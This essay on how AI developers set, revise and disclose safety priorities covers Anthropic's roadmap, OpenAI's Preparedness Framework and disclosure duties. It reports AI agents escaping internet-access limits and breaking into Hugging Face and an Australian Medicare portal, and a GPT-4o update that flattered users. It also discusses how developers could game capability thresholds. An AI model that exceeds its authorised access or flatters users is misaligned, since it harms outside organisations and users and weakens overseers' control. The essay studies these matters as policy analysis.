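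Developers can avoid this problem by tying a safeguard to an event instead of a calendar date. Under Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy, a dangerous capability triggered the safeguards whenever it appeared. A new rule applies the same approach on a small scale. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

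A rule like this doesn't go out of date when progress speeds up, but someone has to enforce it. Safety research is exempt from the 14 days, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

### Whether a revisable goal binds anyone

thezvi calls the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The value of the old levels to outsiders, he argues, was that they tied Anthropic's hands. When a safeguard turned out to be expensive, the company would have to build it anyway or admit that it hadn't. A company that can rewrite its goals at any time is asking for trust, and outsiders need that trust most when a safeguard is expensive and a rival is close behind.

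Anthropic's statements partly support him. Amodei presents the training delay and the other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and thezvi finds that line conclusive in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

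The reply is that a public log discourages a developer from missing its dates even when nothing forbids it. Anthropic's earlier conduct shows what can happen without one. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. When it reached the third in May 2025, it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Obsolete found that Anthropic's page of past versions didn't flag the change, and that readers had to open a linked document showing the edits. By contrast, anyone who opens the roadmap can see within a minute that Anthropic moved the moonshots and retired the alignment goal.

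Someone still has to penalize a developer for dropping a goal. Staff might do so. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take an interest in the practice. People who joined for that reason could presumably leave if Anthropic dropped the practice. Investors seem less likely to object. Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record a month after retiring the alignment goal.

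A log can also encourage a company to set goals that it can't fail to meet. The first two goals Anthropic completed were to start two projects and to write an internal report. The monitoring goal due in January only requires Anthropic to be "moving toward" monitoring everything, which it could do for years without getting there.

Thezvi is right that nothing in the roadmap stops Anthropic from doing what it likes. The log is still worth having because outsiders who know what to look for can use it to judge each change.

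### Telling a revision from a retreat

Anthropic says it will try to avoid making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". But a team often can't execute because its managers reassigned its staff, and the managers can then truthfully call the delay a change of priorities.

Suppose the developer of the leaking agent postpones the fix from 1 July to 1 October, saying it needs the engineers to repair a flaw that could injure people. This explanation is believable if the developer gives it before July, describes the more serious flaw and sets a date for repairing it. By October, readers can see whether it has made that repair. If the developer announces the delay in August, names no other work and launches a new product the same month, readers should assume that it put the product ahead of the fix.

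The moonshot delay looks justified by these signs. Anthropic announced it in advance, set a new date and named the work the staff would move to. The 18,000 repaired security issues suggest that a lot of security work got done, though Anthropic hasn't said how many were on its list of planned improvements.

An earlier change to the Responsible Scaling Policy looks worse. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Later that month it released the first model that needed the standard. The narrower standard may have been more realistic. But a company that relaxes a requirement just before it applies needs a better explanation than one that relaxes it a year ahead, because the people who would have had to meet the requirement benefit immediately.

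The alignment goal falls somewhere between a revision and a retreat. Anthropic gave evidence for dropping one check and admitted that it had done less of another than it intended. But it retired the goal after the deadline and gave no date for a replacement. The October entry will look like a revision if Anthropic sets a new dated alignment goal before its models can automate research, and like a retreat if it doesn't.

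## Criteria for deciding which risks come first

Prioritisation criteria can cover three decisions: which risks a developer watches for, which known flaws it repairs first, and what stops it from releasing a model. A developer can have a detailed rule for one and none for another. The developer of the file-leaking agent might refuse to release any model that helps people make biological weapons, but have no rule for when to repair the leak.

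OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which risks the company tracks and what must happen before a release, but contains very little about which problems to fix first. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the current text, because OpenAI had not listed its promised revision among its safety posts by 9 November 2026.

### OpenAI's five tests for tracking a risk

When OpenAI tracks a risk, it measures the relevant capability for each major release and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a set level. A capability qualifies for tracking if the risk it creates passes five tests.

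The risk must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal chain from the capability to severe harm. For a biological weapon, the chain has five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and OpenAI tests how much a model helps at each.

It must be measurable. OpenAI has to be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.

The risk must be severe, which in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework means that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This bar is much higher than the 50 deaths or billion dollars of damage in the company's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI explains there that the two documents may define catastrophe differently because the Preparedness Framework reflects its own practices and not only legal requirements.

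The outcome must be "net new", meaning nobody could bring it about with the tools of, say, 2021 and no frontier AI. Its scale, its cost and who could cause it are all part of the outcome, so a familiar kind of cyberattack would count as new if AI let an amateur carry it out.

Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. A slow harm that people could treat or reverse does not qualify.

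The tracked list covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The separate research list covers five more.

One of those five is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI moved off the tracked list in 2025. Its main reasons were that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and other things that are hard to get, and that nobody can study the subject fully without classified information. Nuclear weapons pass the severity test, so a risk can leave the tracked list without becoming less deadly.

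OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, although it doesn't injure anyone directly, because much faster research could produce new dangers before the company learned to control them. That seems a good reason, but it shows how much room the tests leave for interpretation. OpenAI calls the process a "holistic risk assessment".

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts risks by cause into four groups: misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm; misalignment, where an AI system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend; mistakes, where the system doesn't realise it is doing harm; and structural risks, which arise from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

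The paper focuses on severe harm from misuse and misalignment. The researchers expected ordinary safety engineering, such as careful testing, to prevent most mistakes. They left out structural risks because addressing them often requires new institutions or norms, which one developer can't create alone.

This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but the leaking agent fits it awkwardly. If the agent doesn't understand that the upload is harmful, the leak is a mistake that the developer should already know how to prevent, and a patient might ask why the repair takes nine months.

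Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was closer to OpenAI's tests. It covered large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, if an AI model directly caused it and it would not have happened without the model. Anthropic also explains some individual choices, such as reordering the security goals in its roadmap, but only for work it had already selected.

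The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Agreement between developers is therefore weaker evidence that they have chosen the right risks than if they had chosen independently.

### Four harms under two rules

Suppose a developer with a popular chatbot is considering four harms. Its model might help someone make a bioweapon, make users emotionally dependent on it over many months, leak files, or give employers biased advice about job applicants. The table applies OpenAI's tests to each.

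| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Clear passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a bioweapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Leaked files | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Biased hiring advice | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Emotional dependence | Arguable | No | Arguable | Arguable | No | 0 |

Leaks and biased advice do happen, but they fail OpenAI's plausibility test, which requires a path to severe harm. The developer can easily measure both, by counting uploads and by sending the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Dependence is harder to measure because it may not appear until someone has used the chatbot for six months.

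Only help with a bioweapon passes every test, so the developer would track that risk and none of the others. OpenAI doesn't rank risks by the number of tests they pass. The last column does, but only so that the ranking can be compared with one based on expected harm to all affected people, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by the number of people it would hurt and how badly it would hurt each one.

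All but two of the figures below are invented. A life is valued at $10 million, as in Jones's estimate, and the chatbot has 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave for ChatGPT in spring 2025.

| Harm | Assumptions for one year | Expected harm | Rank by expected harm | Rank by tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 1 in 500 users, at $2,000 each | $2bn | 1 | 4 |
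| Help with a bioweapon | 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths | $1bn | 2 | 1 |
| Biased hiring advice | 200,000 applicants, at $2,000 each | $400m | 3 | 3 |
| Leaked files | 100,000 files, at $500 each | $50m | 4 | 2 |

Emotional dependence rises from last place to first, the bioweapon drops from first to second, biased hiring stays third, and leaked files fall from second place to last.

Ranking risks by expected harm isn't neutral either. If the chance of a bioweapon attack were 1 in 1,000, its expected harm would be $10 billion and the attack would rank first again. Nobody knows which probability is right, and a developer that prefers to work on something else could pick the lower one. Arguably, disasters from which a society might not recover should also get extra weight, which multiplying probability by harm doesn't give them.

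Neither ranking determines which flaw to repair first, because that also depends on what each repair costs. Suppose $1 million would stop all the leaks, $10 million would halve the harm from biased advice, $100 million would halve the risk of a bioweapon, and another $100 million would reduce dependence by a tenth. Each dollar would prevent $50 of harm from leaks, $20 from biased advice, $5 from bioweapons and $2 from dependence. A developer with only a few spare engineers this month should assign them to the leaks, even though leaks do the least harm overall. With enough money, it should pay for all four repairs.

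### How slow and scattered harms drop out

The five tests are less neutral than they look. None of them mentions emotional dependence or job applicants, but the severity test works best for disasters that can be described as one event. The threat model is less obvious when a million people are each somewhat worse off, at different times and for partly different reasons.

The measurability criterion can also be circular. If a developer has no test for dependence, it doesn't track it, and then it has less reason to build a test. OpenAI's research list should help, since one of its purposes is to improve measurement, but it includes only capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm.

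A decent argument for putting fast harms first is that a developer can notice a harm that builds up over years and change course, but would get no second chance to prevent a pandemic. This holds only if someone is monitoring the slow harms, and it is weaker when the people hurt aren't customers, since a rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used a model.

OpenAI says that setting a high bar ensures the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many smaller harms. Its framework gives no comparable tests for ordering that wider work, so readers can find out why OpenAI puts bioweapons first but not where it ranks a harm such as biased hiring advice.

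### Why persuasion left the list

Persuasion was one of OpenAI's tracked categories until April 2025, when version 2 of the framework removed it without adding it to the research list.

OpenAI gave several reasons for leaving persuasion out of its framework. It already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views. It thought that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it was supporting state bills in Florida and California on provenance (records of where content came from). It also said persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which use a specific definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely on its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

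The argument about severity depends on whether one counts the harm per voter or per election. Persuading one voter does little harm, but swinging an election could affect millions of people. It would be very difficult, though, to show that a model had swung an election, or to express the result in deaths or dollars.

The argument that the problem needs a societal solution is weaker, because this isn't one of the five tests and OpenAI doesn't apply the idea to other risks. In its framework, OpenAI also promises to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness for the most dangerous biological capabilities, but nobody takes this as a reason to stop testing models for help with bioweapons.

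Terms of service also restrain only the people who use a model, so they don't prevent a model from manipulating or flattering its users when no one has asked it to.

Persuasion has since reappeared in other documents. OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, covers harmful manipulation. In October the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions, but OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text.

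### What blocks a release

OpenAI's rule for the risks it tracks has two levels, High and Critical. The company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model that reaches High, and even during development for a model that reaches Critical. In cybersecurity, a model would reach High if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It would reach Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

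An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's top leadership can reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High standard "super vague" and finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The complaint is fair, since two honest people could interpret the standard's word "sufficiently" differently without either breaking the rule.

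OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, then judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The announcement is the most useful of these conditions for outsiders, because they can check it.

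The first real case under the Critical rule came in August 2026. OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company did pause work on Astra.

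In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The published rule probably helped to stop the work, but the public had no finished standard for judging when it should restart.

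### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025. Nine days later it began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

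Training was part of the cause. OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well on several signals, and for this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked progress. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process, and the company had no release test for sycophancy.

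Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had only their impressions as a reason to hold back the update, and released it because the trial users liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

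OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's impression, and even if user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy.

The old process gave the most weight to the evidence that was easiest to collect, and that evidence came from people who were enjoying the flattery. With 500 million weekly users, a small rate of serious harm would have mattered. If the update had reached all of them and led one in 100,000 to do something that caused a grave injury, 5,000 people would have been injured, enough to meet the framework's severity bar. (The rate is invented, and OpenAI gives no estimate of the injuries, if there were any.)

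The quick reversal supports OpenAI's view that it can correct some problems after release. But users could easily notice sycophancy in a single conversation. Emotional dependence that develops slowly might look like success for months, because people would come back more often and give plenty of thumbs-up ratings.

### Arguments about publishing the criteria

Published criteria make it harder for a developer to apply a looser standard to a model it is keen to sell. They could also help competitors agree on common rules, since companies can't hold one another to standards they keep private. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, starting with whether a developer can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI argued that common standards would let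 a company be careful without losing ground to its rivals.

Publishing criteria also lets outsiders dispute them. The exercise with the four harms was possible only because OpenAI published its tests, and anyone who thinks emotional dependence should get a "yes" for severity can make that case to the company.

The strongest reason to publish, in my̶ 

view, is that it tells people what the developer is leaving for later. Fortune could report the removal of persuasion a day after it happened because OpenAI had published both the old list and the new one. By contrast, the framework gave ChatGPT's users no way to know that tests for deception rarely blocked a release. OpenAI explained that only after the update had gone wrong.

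One objection is that nobody can write good judgement down. The sycophancy case partly supports this, since the testers noticed a problem that no existing rule described. OpenAI has met the same difficulty with safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

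But a rule can specify whose judgement counts without deciding the conclusion in advance. OpenAI's new release rule, for example, lets a tester's impression outweigh a successful user trial. Unwritten judgement also fails sometimes. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as Constantin reports, it had underestimated the model's abilities. Its monitoring rules are now stricter, so a similar misjudgement about one model should matter less.

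The other objection is that companies will game published rules. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement shows how they might. One sign that a model is Critical is that it produces a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could wait until several months had passed, and after three months it would have about three new generations. OpenAI includes an earlier warning sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, but a company could argue for a long time about whether an agent met that description.

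Keeping the threshold secret wouldn't stop the developer from gaming it, because the developer wrote it. Publishing it at least lets outsiders notice when a company stays just below it. Gaming is a bigger worry if a regulator attaches penalties to the threshold, since the developer then gains more by staying below it.

A developer could reduce both problems by publishing the risks it decided not to prioritize, with its reason for each decision and a date to review it. For emotional dependence, the entry might read: "We do not track this risk because we have no reliable test for it. Four researchers are building one, and we will review this decision on 1 March."

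## Notifying users, bystanders and the public

A developer could warn people with a list of postponed risks. It could also tell them about harm that has already happened or a flaw it hasn't fixed yet. A hospital using the file-leaking agent would probably want to hear about the flaw first.

### Incidents, open flaws and postponed risks

In an incident notice, a developer reports something that has happened, such as "On 3 May our agent uploaded one of your patients' files to a public website." In a flaw notice, it describes a problem that still exists: "About once in a thousand jobs, our agent uploads a file without asking." In a plan notice, it explains why it is delaying work on a risk: "We will start this repair in six months, because the engineers who could do it are working on a more dangerous flaw."

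If the hospital gives the agent 2,000 jobs a day, the agent will leak about two files a day, or roughly 540 over the nine months. If the developer sends a flaw notice on the first day, the hospital can stop giving the agent patients' files and prevent almost all of the leaks. If the developer sends only incident notices, the hospital learns of the problem only after a file is public. A plan notice prevents no leaks by itself, but it helps the hospital decide whether to renew its contract.

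OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, commits the company to something close to flaw notices. OpenAI intends to report unintended behaviour even before it has finished investigating or correcting it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. One of the first cases it reported dates from October 2025, when a model under test uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service so it could cite the file as a source. The public learned of this about eleven months later. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

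Since the reports don't give rates, a hospital couldn't use them to work out how many files it might lose.

### Who should hear about the nine-month flaw

The hospital's claim to be notified is the easiest to justify, because it pays the developer, has security staff who can change how the agent works, and has duties to its patients. The developer should tell the hospital about the flaw at once, give the rate of leaks and the expected date of the fix, and write again if the date slips. The developer should also report each leak in enough detail for the hospital to identify the patient.

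Suppose a student uses the free version of the agent to sort out her tax papers. If she gives it five jobs a week, she will give it about 195 in nine months, and the chance that it leaks at least one of her files is about 18 per cent. The developer may owe her less technical support because she pays nothing, but it owes her the same warning, since a leaked tax return does her the same damage whether or not she pays. The warning would be easy to provide, because a line of text that appears when she attaches a file would be enough.

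The patient is harder to reach because only the hospital can match the file to a person. The developer has to tell the hospital about the flaw and rely on it to tell the patient. A patient who hears of the flaw in advance can do little except ask the hospital to stop using the agent.

Sometimes there is no intermediary, such as a hospital, between the developer and the people affected. If a criminal uses the agent to cheat strangers, neither the developer nor the victims know beforehand who will be cheated, so only a public notice can reach them.

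The public can use the rate of leaks, the total so far and the date of the fix, since journalists can compare them with a rival's figures and lawmakers can ask why the repair takes so long. The public has no claim to the details of one patient's leak, and the developer may have to leave out how the flaw works to avoid helping attackers.

### Four arguments for notice

The argument from informed choice has three premises:

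1. People are entitled to decide for themselves which risks to run for the sake of a benefit.
2. Nobody can decide about a risk without knowing of it.
3. The developer knows that the agent leaks files, and its users don't.

The developer should therefore tell users before they hand over their files, even those who would do so anyway, because the argument rests on their right to decide, not on what happens to the files. Its weak point is that many people have no choice. For example, neither a nurse whose employer requires the agent nor her patient can refuse it.

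The argument that notice lets people protect themselves depends on three assumptions about results, any of which could be false. It assumes that some people could easily avoid a harm if they knew about it, that the notice would reach them in time, and that avoiding the harm would be worth the trouble of sending and reading the notice.

Suppose the agent has ten million free users and would leak 100,000 files at a cost of $500 each, or $50 million in all. If each user spends 20 seconds reading a warning, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the warning costs them about $1.1 million. It is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 2 per cent of the leaks, and it may not achieve even that, because many people click through warnings without reading them.

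Accountability to those who bear the risk is a different kind of reason for notifying people. On this argument, whoever imposes a serious risk on others owes them an explanation, and people can't question or penalise a decision they have never heard of. The developer must therefore tell the patient what it decided and why, even if the patient can do nothing to avoid the leak. This justifies plan notices as well as incident notices, because the developer's reasons for waiting nine months are part of the explanation.

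The duty to explain seems most plausible where a risk is large, falls mainly on people who get little in return, and isn't already subject to rules that those people helped to choose. One could object that drivers also impose risks on strangers and don't write to pedestrians. But drivers follow public rules and carry insurance, and most pedestrians benefit from other people's driving. An AI developer largely writes its own rules about which flaws to fix first.

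The last argument concerns people who can't leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to an organisation that is getting worse: people can stop dealing with it, or they can complain and try to change it. Applied to AI developers, the argument runs:

1. A customer who dislikes a risk can cancel a subscription.
2. Bystanders bear some of the same risk and have nothing to cancel.
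3. People who can't escape a risk that someone else imposes on them should have some influence over it.
4. They can't use that influence unless they hear of the developer's plan while it can still change.

If these premises are true, a developer should publish its plan early and give outsiders a way to respond. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. "Some influence" could mean a chance to comment or a veto, and if every affected person had a veto, nobody could release anything. Bystanders might not need a separate say if elected governments can speak for them, but a government can do that only if it knows about the risk, and a person in Australia doesn't vote for the government that regulates a developer in San Francisco.

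### Consent in medicine and warnings after a sale

Doctors must tell patients about a treatment's important risks and the alternatives to it, and patients must understand and agree freely. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American appeals court held that a doctor's duty to explain depends on what a patient needs to know to decide, not on what doctors usually mention. That standard would work well for the leaking agent. The developer would have to disclose what a sensible hospital would want to know, including a leak rate of one in a thousand.

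The comparison with surgery fails for bystanders because a patient's refusal stops the operation, while a developer can release an AI model despite a bystander's objection. If the developer needed everyone's consent, one person could stop a product that millions want. Decisions about a city's water supply are a closer match. Officials can add fluoride without each resident's signed consent, but they announce the proposal, hear objections and answer to voters.

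Product law has a duty that looks better suited to the nine-month flaw. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts consult, a seller must warn people about a danger after a sale if four conditions are met. The seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk. It can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the danger. They can receive the warning and act on it. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of sending the warning.

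A warning to the hospital would pass all of these tests, but one to the patient would fail at least one of them because the developer can't identify the patient.

The duty was designed for products that the seller no longer controls. A company that sold a dangerous saw ten years ago can't modify it from a distance, so a warning letter may be the best it can do. An AI developer usually runs its agent on its own servers and could switch off uploads immediately. If it sends a warning but leaves uploads on for nine months, it leaves its customers to prevent the leaks. The duty also depends on a sale, but in the two best-documented intrusions of 2026 the developer was testing its own models.

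### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, ran a website where researchers could look up health statistics. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of the site while researching spending on medicines for an internal test. Almost a hundred pages of official emails and messages, tabled by the government in parliament in November, show how slowly people were told. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) goes through them day by day.

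| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent accesses the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing old tests |
| 1 September | Sam Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and doesn't raise it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
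| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the national cyber agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology and a fuller account |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

The August date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and the September meeting from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

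The public heard about the intrusion 98 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't know about it for the first 54 days. It then took 30 days to email Services Australia, and another 14 passed before Albanese's announcement. A rule requiring prompt notice could have removed most of the last 44 days, but only better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government could have shortened the first 54. The government had not detected the intrusion itself, and Albanese said an inquiry would look into why, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

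ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed its 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a good reason to delay a full report, but a poor reason to delay a first warning. The flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it in mid-September, so for a month OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government server that anyone else might have found.

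The email was also inaccurate, despite the wait. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, meaning passwords and similar keys. But in its published account of 28 September, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, OpenAI listed credentials among the things its model had retrieved.

OpenAI's choice of address fits its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, under which the company generally reports weaknesses through the recipient's own channel for them and prefers a security email address. That is normal practice for a researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software. Here, OpenAI's own model had used the flaw, yet the company still presented its message as a report about a "security vulnerability". The government bore some blame too. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said that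 staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. But OpenAI's chief executive had met the deputy prime minister nine days earlier, so the company could hardly claim to have had no other way to reach the government.

At the October hearing, Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the company's response "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI now tells affected organisations immediately and updates them regularly. OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026).

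Fast notices will contain mistakes, as the Australian government's did. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the government told the public about the Medicare portal, Marles also said the agents' visits to three other government sites appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that one of the three, a crime statistics service in New South Wales, had returned internal settings and logs. OpenAI also said it was unclear whether some of the material from the Victorian health department should have been accessible. An early notice is much safer to rely on if the sender lists what it doesn't yet know and says when it will write again.

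Informed choice is almost irrelevant here because Services Australia hadn't bought the agent. Nobody outside OpenAI could have, since it was an experimental model that the company never meant to release. The agency had a very good claim to early notice on the ground of self-protection, because once it knew, it closed the portal and moved the data to a more secure system. Medicare patients had hardly any claim on that ground, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached their records and there was nothing for them to do.

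The patients' claim to be notified rests on accountability. A foreign company's software had entered a public system that they pay for, and they were entitled to ask both the company and their government how it happened. Public notice led to a taskforce, tough questioning in parliament and an inquiry into whether OpenAI had broken the law. The inquiry's findings will inform the AI legislation that the government plans for 2027.

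That gives Australians a say, but only after the event. To have a say beforehand, they would have needed a plan notice by early June that OpenAI was testing an experimental model on the open internet without all the safeguards it uses in its public products. It's hard to see how an ordinary Australian could have used such a notice, but a government security agency could have asked OpenAI which sites the model might visit and whom to call if something went wrong.

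### Hugging Face and the request for logs

OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion at Hugging Face much faster. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible and published findings it called preliminary, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026). OpenAI had therefore shown that it could publish incomplete information quickly three weeks before it discovered the Medicare case.

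An obvious difference is that Hugging Face had already gone public. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, as CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes. OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026 but decided not to disclose it. The company later explained that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. These cases suggest a problem with leaving the timing to the developer, though two or three aren't enough to prove a pattern. An organisation that hasn't detected an intrusion needs notification more than one that has, but it can't pressure the developer to provide it.

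OpenAI's reporting framework doesn't fully solve this. Complex cases, particularly those that affect outsiders, go on a slower track, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Unlike the faster tracks, this one has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, although OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. A developer may well need a long investigation before publishing a full report, but not before phoning the victim, so the two need separate deadlines.

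Representative Greg Casar (2026) led a letter from members of the US Congress who wanted more than a notice. The letter, sent on 10 August, asked OpenAI for the logs of what the agents had done. OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not provide the logs. Instead, the company referred Casar to its own presentation and blog post, to reports by Hugging Face and a security company, and to assessments by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

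Casar replied on 2 September that this was insufficient. He objected that the outside investigators had been given six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their reports had nevertheless revealed that about 700 agents took part in the attack, making it far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested. They also showed that agents had first got past OpenAI's limits on internet access on 26 May, and that OpenAI had let the tests continue after its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July.

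On 27 June, OpenAI could not have issued an incident notice, because there was no intrusion at Hugging Face to report. It could have issued a flaw notice, telling the large software platforms that its test agents were getting out onto the internet and asking them to watch for unusual activity. The logs might show whether OpenAI understood its own warning signs well enough to do that.

Casar gave OpenAI until 15 September to answer a list of questions, some of which don't require logs. He asked how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. The public would learn more about how far to trust OpenAI's notices from those two numbers than from a detailed account of any one incident.

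Other questions concern whether OpenAI's account is complete, such as whether it had identified every unauthorised action its models took. The company's word can't settle that, so someone outside has to see the records. Publishing them in full might expose attack methods and other companies' data. Longer access for independent investigators, with no cut-off at 13 July, would meet most of Casar's objection without that risk.

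### Evidence on whether disclosure works

Researchers have studied disclosure for decades in other fields, and the results are mixed.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested one common form of disclosure, that of conflicts of interest, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of coins in several jars and paid them more for accurate guesses. These estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two, the advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high, and in one of those two the estimators knew about this incentive.

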